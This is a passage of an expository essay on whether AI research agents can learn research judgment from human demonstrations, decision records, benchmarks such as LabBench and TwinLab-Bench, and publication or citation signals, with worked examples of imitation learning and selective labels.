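Two game-playing systems give some idea of what demonstrations add when a developer can also reward results. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) taught a model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, using the same mouse and keyboard controls people use. Online videos of the game don't include the player's key presses, so the OpenAI team recorded contractors' key presses and mouse movements as they played. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labeling model that could infer the keys from the video.

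The labeling model's task was easier than an imitator's because it could use what happened next in the video. For example, if a tree trunk breaks, the player was probably holding down the attack button. The labeling model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a second model to imitate the players. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labeled play might have been enough to train the labeling model.

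The imitator learned to chop down trees and make simple items, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Further training on more specific demonstrations helped. After training again on those of the 70,000 hours of video that showed players starting a new game, it crafted 5.5 times as much but learned no new skills. When it was trained instead on new recordings of contractors building a house, it crafted 59 times as much and began to make wooden and stone tools.

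Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A model that started from random behavior earned almost no reward in about 1.3 million ten-minute games. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, which a model pressing keys at random almost never does. A model that had first imitated people, and then the videos of new games, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of games. Human players made it in 12%, although the model collected diamonds slightly more often. The model needed a penalty for drifting too far from its behavior before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, it lost skills it had learned from people before those skills could earn a reward.

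Human demonstrations turned out to be unnecessary in the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network for DeepMind's program AlphaGo on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and this copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet the original worked better as a guide for AlphaGo's search, which looks ahead through possible moves. The team attributed this to people considering a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement had made the copy concentrate on a single best one.

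In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version later won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but also used human data. Master also had some hand-designed inputs, so its loss wasn't necessarily due to the human games.

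The team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Unlike the Pong network that relied on the symbol, this one may have learned no false cues and lost because the human moves it imitated weren't the best moves.

Research differs from both games in ways that matter for these results. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can play millions of games in a few days. The Minecraft experiment used 1.3 million games. The same number of TasteVal attempts would cost about $370 million at Claude Opus 5.5's average cost per attempt. Slow, expensive practice makes demonstrations more attractive but no easier to learn from. Much of what matters to a researcher never appears on her screen, whereas a Go board shows everything that matters in a position.

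Research agents also don't start from random behavior. A language model has already learned to imitate a great deal of human writing, and it can write and run an experiment without further demonstrations. It therefore won't need millions of attempts to succeed once by chance, as the Minecraft model would have. But to be useful, recordings of researchers have to teach it something it hasn't already learned from papers, code and discussions.

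### Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

Chess models trained to imitate people can, in some cases, play better than the people they copy. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 is expected to take more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000.

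Whether a model trained on researchers' choices can outperform them depends on how it chooses its moves. Suppose several researchers each choose among ten experiments, one of which is the best. Each researcher picks the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A model trained on their choices learns to give the best experiment a probability of 40% and each of the others about 6.7%. If it chooses according to those probabilities, it will match the researchers' 40%, but if it always takes the most probable option, it will be right every time.

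A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among its options. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely option, which amounts to a majority vote among its teachers. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every teacher is equally represented in each situation, a model that exactly copies their average behavior can't do better than the best of them. In their chess experiments, the models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a weak player might blunder but most players wouldn't.

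As with pooling experts' judgments, the vote helps only if the teachers make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a stronger player who makes random errors, while one rated 1500 makes errors that other players share.

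A majority vote also has a drawback for research taste, because it removes unusual good choices along with unusual bad ones. If only one expert in ten would have tried the idea that turned out to work, a low-temperature imitator would never try it. This loss is small in routine debugging but could be large when choosing problems.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways in which an imitator can surpass its teachers. It can combine specialists, following one person on data and another on statistics, as long as each mostly works within their own specialty. Research traces could plausibly meet that condition. It can also combine facts that no single teacher put together, if the training data is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations. But the paper does not cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their chess result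 is not evidence that imitators can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Models trained on human research histories

Public recordings of researchers at work now exist, though not on the scale of the Minecraft videos. They include two datasets from p(doom), a group that wants to train models on recordings of computer work. Its *crowd-code-dataset-1.0* contains individual character edits, navigation and terminal use from 25 people over six months. Its *AGI-CAST* contains more than 600 hours of screen recordings of its own researchers, collected for behavioral cloning. In Minecraft, models trained by imitation began making crafting tables only when they had more than 5,000 hours of data, although a pretrained language model might need less.

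So far, the closest thing to a research agent trained on human traces is one trained on code histories. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and looked for projects whose public code showed at least a month of development before the paper appeared. A language model read each project's saved changes in order and grouped them into decisions. For example, it grouped changing a component called a router, updating the training script and plotting the results into a single decision to study a new router. This produced 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, which represent only about 4% of the papers.

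They then trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to predict each decision from the ones before it. Another model scored the predictions from 0 to 4 on whether they made the same kind of change to the same part of the project as the researchers had. Qwen3-8B got better at predicting the exact text of human decisions throughout imitation training, but its score stopped improving after the third pass through the data. Rewarding it directly for similarity to the human decision then raised the score from 1.20 to 1.51.

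In another experiment, Gong and colleagues had a language model summarize lessons from 19 of the projects, then gave the lessons to a second model as advice. The advice raised the second model's score from 1.33 to 1.62, averaged over predictions from one, two or three earlier decisions. Advice drawn from the final papers left the score at 1.33, and advice drawn from the same decisions in scrambled order raised it only to 1.35. This is some of the best evidence that the order of the work contains information that the paper doesn't. However, advice drawn from code histories may also raise the score by helping a model guess what kind of thing the test counts as a decision, without helping it judge what to do next.

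None of these scores measures whether the research would have gone better. The researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of the decisions in the dataset, but imitation gives a model equal credit for predicting those. The model is also given only the earlier decisions, not the experimental results that the researchers could see. Those results are the most important hidden context in this dataset. Code histories rarely keep them in a usable form, and the extraction process discarded notebook outputs. If a researcher dropped a router because it increased the error, the model would be shown only that the router was removed.

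Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, collected 4,465 histories of people working on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and included a score for each saved version where one was available. On seven competitions, they compared people with two agent systems, Codex and MLEvolve, both using GPT-5.4 mini. People made a major change of approach in 25% of their steps, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. The best people sometimes went back to an approach they had set aside, and 78% of the time they ended up with a better version than the one they had returned to. In all their runs, Codex did this once and MLEvolve never did.

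Yan and colleagues used these histories to write roughly a thousand tokens of advice, such as adding new models to a combination rather than adjusting the weights of the existing ones. The advice improved Codex's score in five of the seven competitions and made no clear difference in the other two. Some of Codex's habits moved toward those of the best people, while others overshot or barely changed. Training an agent on the histories might change more of these habits, but Yan and colleagues didn't do this, and nobody else appears to have tried it. More generally, no public study seems to have trained an agent on recordings of researchers and then measured the quality of its research.

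### Demonstrations from another model

Developers can get demonstrations much more cheaply from a stronger model. In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (March 2026), Cai and Behl trained two small models on about 34,000 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 at machine learning tasks. GPT-5 also wrote the tasks. It proposed 1,000 topics, chose a public dataset for most of them, and wrote starter code and a scoring program. It then tested each task and tried to fix any errors, after which about 500 tasks worked.

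Cai and Behl aimed to collect 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each task. They kept those that included at least one successful submission and weren't too long. At each step of an attempt, GPT-5 wrote a short rationale and then a command, such as one to edit a file or start a training run. The smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate these steps. On MLGym, a set of 13 tasks in which an agent tries to improve a working solution, the smaller models' overall scores rose by 9% and 12%.

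Some of the gain may have come from learning MLGym's format. The practice tasks used the same kinds of files, commands and submissions as MLGym, and Cai and Behl didn't test the models on anything else. They also didn't test which parts of their method mattered, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping only successful attempts.

GPT-5 has several advantages over people as a source of demonstrations. It can attempt the same task hundreds of times, it has no privacy to protect, and the record can include every file and output it saw, with no unrecorded conversations missing. Other systems are producing similar data as a by-product of their research. *Camyla* (2026), a system for research on medical images, comes with a log that other developers can use for training. The log contains 232,499 events from 62 experiments, 22 of which were unsuccessful.

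But Cai and Behl's models learned from GPT-5's choices, including any recurring mistakes, and the data included no tasks that GPT-5 couldn't solve. Imitating a stronger model is a good way to bring a weaker one closer to its level, but it is much less useful to a developer whose model is already among the best, because there is no better model to copy. For that developer, human experts are still worth recording wherever their judgment is better than the model's, which on current evidence is more likely in choosing problems than in running experiments.

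## Decision records that keep the rejected options

A model that imitates an expert learns to make her choices, including the bad ones. A developer could try to correct this by also training the model on results, so that it favors choices that worked. But research records normally contain results only for the options somebody tried. A lab that considers five experiments and runs one doesn't find out how the other four would have gone.

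### Selective labels

Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the correct answer that comes with a training example, and labels are selective when earlier human decisions determined which examples have one. In their bail example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether the defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that does well on them may do badly on those who were jailed.

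The same thing can happen in research. Suppose a team has recorded 100 projects in which it chose between two methods, A and B. It used A in the 90 ordinary projects, and 60% of them succeeded. It used B only in the 10 hardest projects, and 30% of those succeeded. The team doesn't know that B would have succeeded in 70% of the ordinary projects.

| | 90 ordinary projects | 10 hardest projects |
|---|---|---|
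| **Method A** | 60% succeeded | Never tried |
| **Method B** | Never tried (would be 70%) | 30% succeeded |

A model that imitates the team learns to use A for ordinary projects and B for hard ones. Like the team, it succeeds in 54 + 3 = 57 projects out of 100. A model that learns from the results, but has no information about difficulty, always chooses A, because A succeeded 60% of the time and B only 30%. Both models wrongly choose A for ordinary projects. Using B for everything would succeed in 63 + 3 = 66 projects, whereas using A for everything would succeed in only 64 even if A worked on every hard project.

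Recording more projects of the same kind wouldn't help. After 10,000 projects, the second model would still estimate 60% and 30%, only with more confidence. Recording how hard each project was would help a little, because the records would then show that there were no results for B on ordinary projects. But any estimate of how well B works there would still be a guess.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling some of these gaps with expert judgment. Where experts consistently make the same decision, the developer treats that decision as the correct answer. This works if experts who agree are usually right. In the example, it would make matters worse, because everyone on the team avoids B on ordinary projects and the model would learn that B fails there.

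Lakkaraju and her colleagues used disagreement between judges instead. Some judges release many more people than others, so court records include outcomes for many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The same five researchers explain the idea more fully in a companion paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), where they trained a model on New York City arrests to predict who would fail to appear in court. The choice of judge was close to random, so strict and lenient judges heard similar cases. If the stricter judges had been good at spotting risk, the extra people they jailed would have been the riskiest of those the lenient judges released. For one group of judges, all the extra people could have come from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third of them did.

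Laboratories also differ in what they are willing to try. One with a large computing budget may test ideas that a poorer one would reject, and the results can show whether the poorer one was right to reject them. But researchers choose projects that suit them, so two laboratories' results are harder to compare than two judges' cases. If every laboratory rejects an idea, there are no results to compare.

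The bail study also supports imitation. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those a judge was most likely to release. This did much better than the judges. Judges could observe things that the model couldn't, such as a defendant's appearance, but when they departed from the prediction they usually made things worse. Like the chess models that outplayed their teachers, a model that imitates researchers might escape their occasional lapses, but not an error they all make, such as avoiding B.

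### What a decision record contains

Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* proposes a record that would at least preserve the rejected options. Its author invests in AI companies and so may profit if such records become valuable. The essay describes a genome editing group in Cambridge, led by Alasdair Russell, that has begun logging its discussions as they happen. Each idea becomes a point in a growing diagram. Ideas branch when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, merge when separate evidence supports the same conclusion, and go dark when people stop pursuing them.

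Air Street Press argues that each decision record needs six fields. For the researcher whose training run stopped improving, they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| **Evidence at the time** | Error flat at about 3.41 from step 2,000 to step 4,000. Five hours of computing time left. |
| **Options considered** | Restart with a lower learning rate, check the data for duplicates, or let the run continue. |
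| **Expected result, confidence and cost of each** | Lower rate: error falls below 3.3 (60% confident, one hour of computing). Data check: finds a serious fault (25%, three hours of her time). Continue: error starts falling again (10%, two hours of computing). |
| **Choice and reason** | Lower the learning rate, because this is cheap and the most likely to work. |
| **What happened** | Error fell to 3.36 and went flat again. |
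| **Change of view** | The learning rate was at most part of the problem. The data is now the main suspect. |

She has to write the first four fields before she knows the result, and the software has to timestamp them. If she wrote them afterwards, she might falsely remember having doubted the learning rate from the start. When colleagues disagree about a choice, Air Street Press wants the record to keep each person's view instead of combining them into one reason.

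Such a record contains much of what a keystroke recording lacks, including the options she never acted on. It also lets a developer check how good her judgment is. If she makes 50 predictions with 60% confidence, about 30 should come true. If only 15 do, the developer has reason to give her confident choices less weight.

This check covers only the options she tried. For the data check and the longer run, the record contains her expectations but no results. A decision record therefore reveals the selective labels problem but doesn't solve it. A model can learn from the record that she passed over two options and expected little of them, but not whether she was right.

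### Objections to keeping records

People may start writing their records to look good once somebody scores their decisions. Air Street Press acknowledges this and points to electronic lab notebooks, which researchers often tidy up afterwards. Timestamps stop a researcher from rewriting her reasons once she knows the result, but she can still list two weak alternatives to make her favorite look good. She may also be mistaken about why she chose it.

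The essay recommends ten minutes of honest reflection per decision rather than an hour spent on appearances. At that rate, a researcher who recorded six decisions a day would spend an hour on it. She would probably record only the decisions that seemed important at the time and miss some that turned out to matter later.

Registered Reports are a partial precedent. Researchers submit their rationale, methods and planned analysis for review before they collect any data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever they find. Scientists are evidently willing to write down their reasoning in advance when they get something in return. Unlike a Registered Report, which fixes a single plan, a decision record has to be updated as the plan changes.

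A laboratory's constraints can also look like good judgment. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never uses cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on its records would learn that the technique is rarely a good choice. The cost field could prevent this if the researchers wrote down that they would have to buy a microscope. But people seldom list options they could never afford, so a developer would also need records from laboratories with different equipment.

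Failed experiments also need an explanation. An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, because a chemical had degraded, or because there were too few samples to detect the effect. A model that learns from unexplained failures may therefore learn to avoid good ideas. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies from five leading medical journals, in which only 30% of the studies discussed whether they were large enough to detect an effect.

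Even so, records of failure can be valuable. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2016 study in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The conditions the model chose for making new vanadium selenite compounds worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists.

### Finding out what the rejected options would have done

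The most direct remedy for selective labels is to try some of the rejected options. Air Street Press suggests that when two options are plausible and the stakes are high enough, a laboratory should sometimes test the runner-up too. Funders could set aside a small part of a grant for this if the laboratory agrees to deposit both the decision record and the result.

In the example with methods A and B, the team could use B on ten ordinary projects chosen at random. About seven would succeed, which is usually enough to show that B's 30% success rate doesn't apply to ordinary projects. But reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 60% one would take roughly 350 projects with each method. Laboratories would have to pool their results to choose between methods with such similar success rates.

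Trying every option is more practical when experiments are quick and run on a computer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, including changes that made things worse. The experiments took an average of 65 hours of computing on an H100 chip. Claude Opus 5 read some of these records, predicted the results of experiments it had not read about, and picked three of every sixteen to run.

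Regret measured how much improvement the model lost by missing the best of the sixteen. Records from the same research setting reduced regret by an average of 58% compared with no records, and records only from other settings reduced it by 52%. These other settings were fairly similar, since all involved pretraining small language models. The records helped more than extra thinking did. In one setting, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.65 at best without records, but 0.89 with records and the lowest amount of thinking.

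This is good evidence that a model can use other people's failures to choose better experiments. But the records contained only experiments and their results, without the researchers' reasons for choosing them. If results alone improve choices this much, recording the reasons is worth an expert's time only if they add something more. Wang and colleagues also only had the model read the records, and left training on them for later work.

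A cheaper possibility is to simulate the rejected options. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes keeping complete records of what scientific instruments measured and did, and using them to build a digital twin, a computer model of the instrument. The twin could estimate what a different action would have produced one step later, without repeating the experiment. However, the twin would be trained on actions that people chose, so its estimates would be least reliable for actions unlike those.

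### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of whether models can make better research choices than the company's own staff, using decisions where nobody tried the alternative. The test used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.

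Several Claude models read only the work before the detour, and each proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could read how the session ended, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. The judge favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%.

These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a choice that went badly. A second researcher might also have beaten the original choice more than half the time, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison.

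At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time on all detours and 20% of the time on all other research decisions, detours would have to make up about 68% of researchers' decisions for it to beat them half the time. If a quarter were detours, it would win 31% of the time. This estimate is rough because many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, and Anthropic doesn't report Mythos Preview's own win rate on the strong moments.

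The test is better suited to comparing models, because they all faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each score is uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so the increase from 51% to 64% is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge, also a Claude model, had to predict how they would have turned out. Its predictions served as the missing labels, and it may have favored suggestions that resembled its own. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for this bias. The models' low win rate on those moments suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring Claude.

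But the check doesn't rule out hindsight. A judge that ignored the suggestions and considered only whether the researcher's choice had worked out would favor the models on the detours and the researchers on the strong moments, which is the pattern Anthropic found. Hindsight alone wouldn't explain why newer models scored higher than older ones, so the judge must have been responding to something in the suggestions. Anthropic could measure the effect of hindsight by having a second judge compare the same suggestions without reading the ending, or avoid it by running both next steps.

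### LabBench and the laboratory's own choice

Another way to score an agent's choice is to compare it with what a laboratory decided. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) made 20 tasks from records of laboratory work in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory made a decision, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice, and has to commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues grade the agent on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to make more such tasks for partners, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them.

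GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. The agents were better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts in TasteVal, but there the agents could see a score after each experiment, and LabBench gives no such feedback. The low scores are also partly by design, since Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that was trivial for a model.

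Reilly and colleagues took five important decisions that every agent had gotten wrong and added to each task a one-sentence hint pointing to evidence the agent already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In one task, a compound strongly activated a signaling pathway in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The hint to "rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the task from 20% to 75%.

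Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That is plausible, but the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and recognizing that cause and effect was the issue, out of everything in the records, is a large part of research taste. GPT-6 Astra also attempted each hinted task only once, and Reilly and colleagues don't report whether an equally confident but irrelevant hint would have misled it. The result is still encouraging for training, because if a single sentence can redirect a model, short reasons in decision records might teach it which considerations to look for.

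Matching the laboratory's choice doesn't show that an agent chose well, because the laboratory may have lacked equipment or time, or may have been wrong, and nobody ran the options it rejected. Some LabBench answers can be justified without relying on the laboratory's choice. In one task, every agent chose the DNA sample with the larger main peak and overlooked signs that much of the DNA remained uncut, which is a mistake whatever the laboratory did. Biologists also reviewed every task. But when two experiments are both reasonable, an agent loses marks for preferring the one the laboratory didn't choose.

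*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) reduces this problem by scoring agents against what a laboratory later found. Most of its 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. An agent gets the laboratory's notes and data up to a certain point, designs its own experiments within a budget, and submits a report. A second agent plays the laboratory, returning recorded results where they exist and otherwise using programs based on the laboratory's data. The first agent can therefore run different experiments from the laboratory's and still get full marks if they support the right answer.

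Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 45 out of 100, and Opus 5.5 scored 40. A report that misses any essential point gets zero for the whole task. Opus 5.5's most common decision error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The agents in LabBench made a similar mistake with the signaling pathway, so the error probably isn't just a disagreement with one laboratory's preferences.

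TwinLab-Bench also has a selection effect. Most of its questions have an answer because a laboratory, or somebody reanalyzing its data, later found one, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would recognize a promising question that everyone else dropped. The simulated laboratory is most reliable for experiments similar to ones already done.

### Training on papers or on papers plus decision histories

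Air Street Press describes an experiment that could show whether decision records teach taste. A developer would train one model on papers alone and another on papers and decision histories. Both would then rank possible next experiments in projects from unfamiliar laboratories. Experts would rank the same options before anyone knew the results, and an independent reviewer would check the results later. The developer would compare how much each model's choices revealed for the money and time spent, how well its confidence matched its success rate, and how quickly it gave up on weak ideas.

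Testing in unfamiliar laboratories is essential, because if decision histories helped only in the laboratory that produced them, the model might just have learned that laboratory's equipment, habits and current projects. Such knowledge isn't taste, though Air Street Press calls it useful organizational memory and a laboratory might well pay for it.

The experiment would also need controls that the essay doesn't mention. Both models should train on the same amount of text, or the second might do better simply because it had more. A third model should get the options and results without the researchers' reasons. If it did as well as the model with full decision histories, laboratories could skip recording the reasons, which is the most time-consuming part.

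Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The nearest attempt is by Gong and colleagues, who compared advice from papers with advice from code histories. Advice from papers helped only when the model had information about a single earlier decision in a project, while advice from code histories also helped with two or three. But the test measured similarity to the researchers' next decision rather than results, and it didn't include projects from other fields.

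The full experiment would be large but feasible in machine learning. If the model trained on papers picked a worthwhile experiment 50% of the time and the model with decision histories did so 60% of the time, detecting the difference reliably would take about 400 decisions. The developer would have to run only the experiments that the two models picked, at most 800, whereas Wang and colleagues collected 2,653. The study would be much harder in biology, where a single experiment can take weeks and use up irreplaceable material.

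## Learning taste from publication records and expert preferences

Decision records take effort to keep, but every research field already produces a coarser record of judgment. Experts give a verdict on an idea when they accept a paper for publication, cite it, or prefer one proposal to another. A dataset of these verdicts contains ideas and how people received them, but not how researchers reached each idea, including the failed runs and rejected options. If the researcher with the stalled training run eventually published her work, its acceptance would show that reviewers valued the result, but not why she lowered the learning rate.

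Unlike a recording of a single expert, a verdict such as a citation count can combine the choices of hundreds of researchers. This should help when individuals disagree as much as the safety researchers in TASTE did.

### Training on journal tiers

In 2026, a team that included two management specialists tested whether models could learn from institutional traces, the record of what a field has published and in which journals. Experts sorted 19 management journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article from these journals into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that covered the question, motivation, method and claimed contribution but left out the results, authors and journal. The team then used supervised fine-tuning on 4,479 pitches to teach several models to predict a journal's tier from the pitch.

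The test used 120 newer articles, 30 from each tier.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 11 untuned frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The expert vote is weaker than it sounds because each expert rated only eight pitches and each pitch got about three votes, compared with about 21 from the junior researchers. When the team simulated junior panels as small as the expert ones, accuracy fell only from 41% to 36%. This small drop suggests that the voters shared many of their errors or were judging something other than journal tier. They had been asked to rate the quality of the idea, while the models had been given thousands of examples of the tiers.

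Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage seems to come from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. GPT-5.2 picked the correct tier only 31% of the time, but when shown two pitches and asked which was better, it matched the journal ranking 78.7% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 55% and 84.3% on the same two tests, so the gap between the two models was 24 percentage points for picking tiers and about 6 for direct comparisons. Six of the 11 untuned models also rated pitches too generously, never putting any in the lowest tier.

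The team repeated the training in seven more social sciences, with 200 test pitches in each. The best fine-tuned model reached 85.5% in psychology, 69.5% in economics, 67.5% in communication, 65.5% in sociology, 58.5% in political science, 55.5% in business and finance, and 55% in public administration. Across all eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9%. Only the management study had human judges, so the other results don't show that the models beat experts in those fields.

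Subject matter may explain much of the psychology result. The fair tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the limited tier includes *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could learn that pitches about religion usually belong in the limited tier without judging their quality. Untuned models score close to chance, and the team argues from this that the text alone doesn't reveal the tier. But untuned models have no information about how the team ranked the journals, and fine-tuning supplies it. Models trained only on management also did much worse in the other seven fields, averaging between 32% and 38%, so most of what they had learned was specific to management.

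Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the fine-tuned models than for the experts, whose confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. A developer could therefore use such a model to sort the clearest cases and leave the rest to people. But the selective labels problem also applies here, because every pitch came from a published article and the models weren't trained on ideas that researchers abandoned or couldn't publish anywhere.

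### Training a judge on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by citations instead of journal tiers. The researchers made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Both papers came from the same subfield and a similar date, because older papers and papers in larger fields collect more citations. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

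They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It starts by training a judge, a model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in words, and predicts which has more citations. For each pair, the judge writes eight answers. A correct answer gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

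A = (r − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns to reason more like it did in the two correct answers. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

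At test time, the judge saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first paper would score zero. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, the best of the trained judges on the main test.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
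| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, an AI conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The judge's training data ended in 2024, but it could also predict citations for later papers. To test it more strictly on unseen fields, Tong and colleagues trained another copy only on computer science. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. These gains are smaller than those from training on all fields, but they suggest some of what the judge learned applies across subjects.

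Some of the improvement came from more consistent answers. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training, far below random guessing, so it must usually have changed its answer when the order changed. Its rise to 61.9% is therefore weak evidence of how much judgment it gained. The test pairs were also easier than the training pairs because they had wider citation gaps.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained judge's lead of 1.1 points is well within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. This fits the management result, where untuned models were much better at comparing two pitches than at naming a tier. Frontier models seem to have already learned much of what can be learned from papers about which published ideas a field prefers. Training a small judge may still be worthwhile because training a second model requires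 a huge number of comparisons, and a small judge is cheaper to run.

The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether such judgment can be put into words. In the management study, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier scored only 40.3%, well below models trained to give the tier directly. The team took this as a sign that the judgment is tacit. But they tested only one kind of reinforcement learning, and Tong and colleagues' judge learned well while reasoning in words.

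### Rewarding ideas that a judge prefers

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to teach another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7. Training then makes the winning ideas more likely, using the same calculation of advantage.

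After training on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, the larger version of Scientific Thinker beat the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons. On papers published after those in its training set, it won 83%. It also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training.

Citation data accounts for only part of this gain. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never been trained on citations, Scientific Thinker still beat its untrained version 73% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding ideas that a language model judged favorably. The judge's citation training added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on the later papers.

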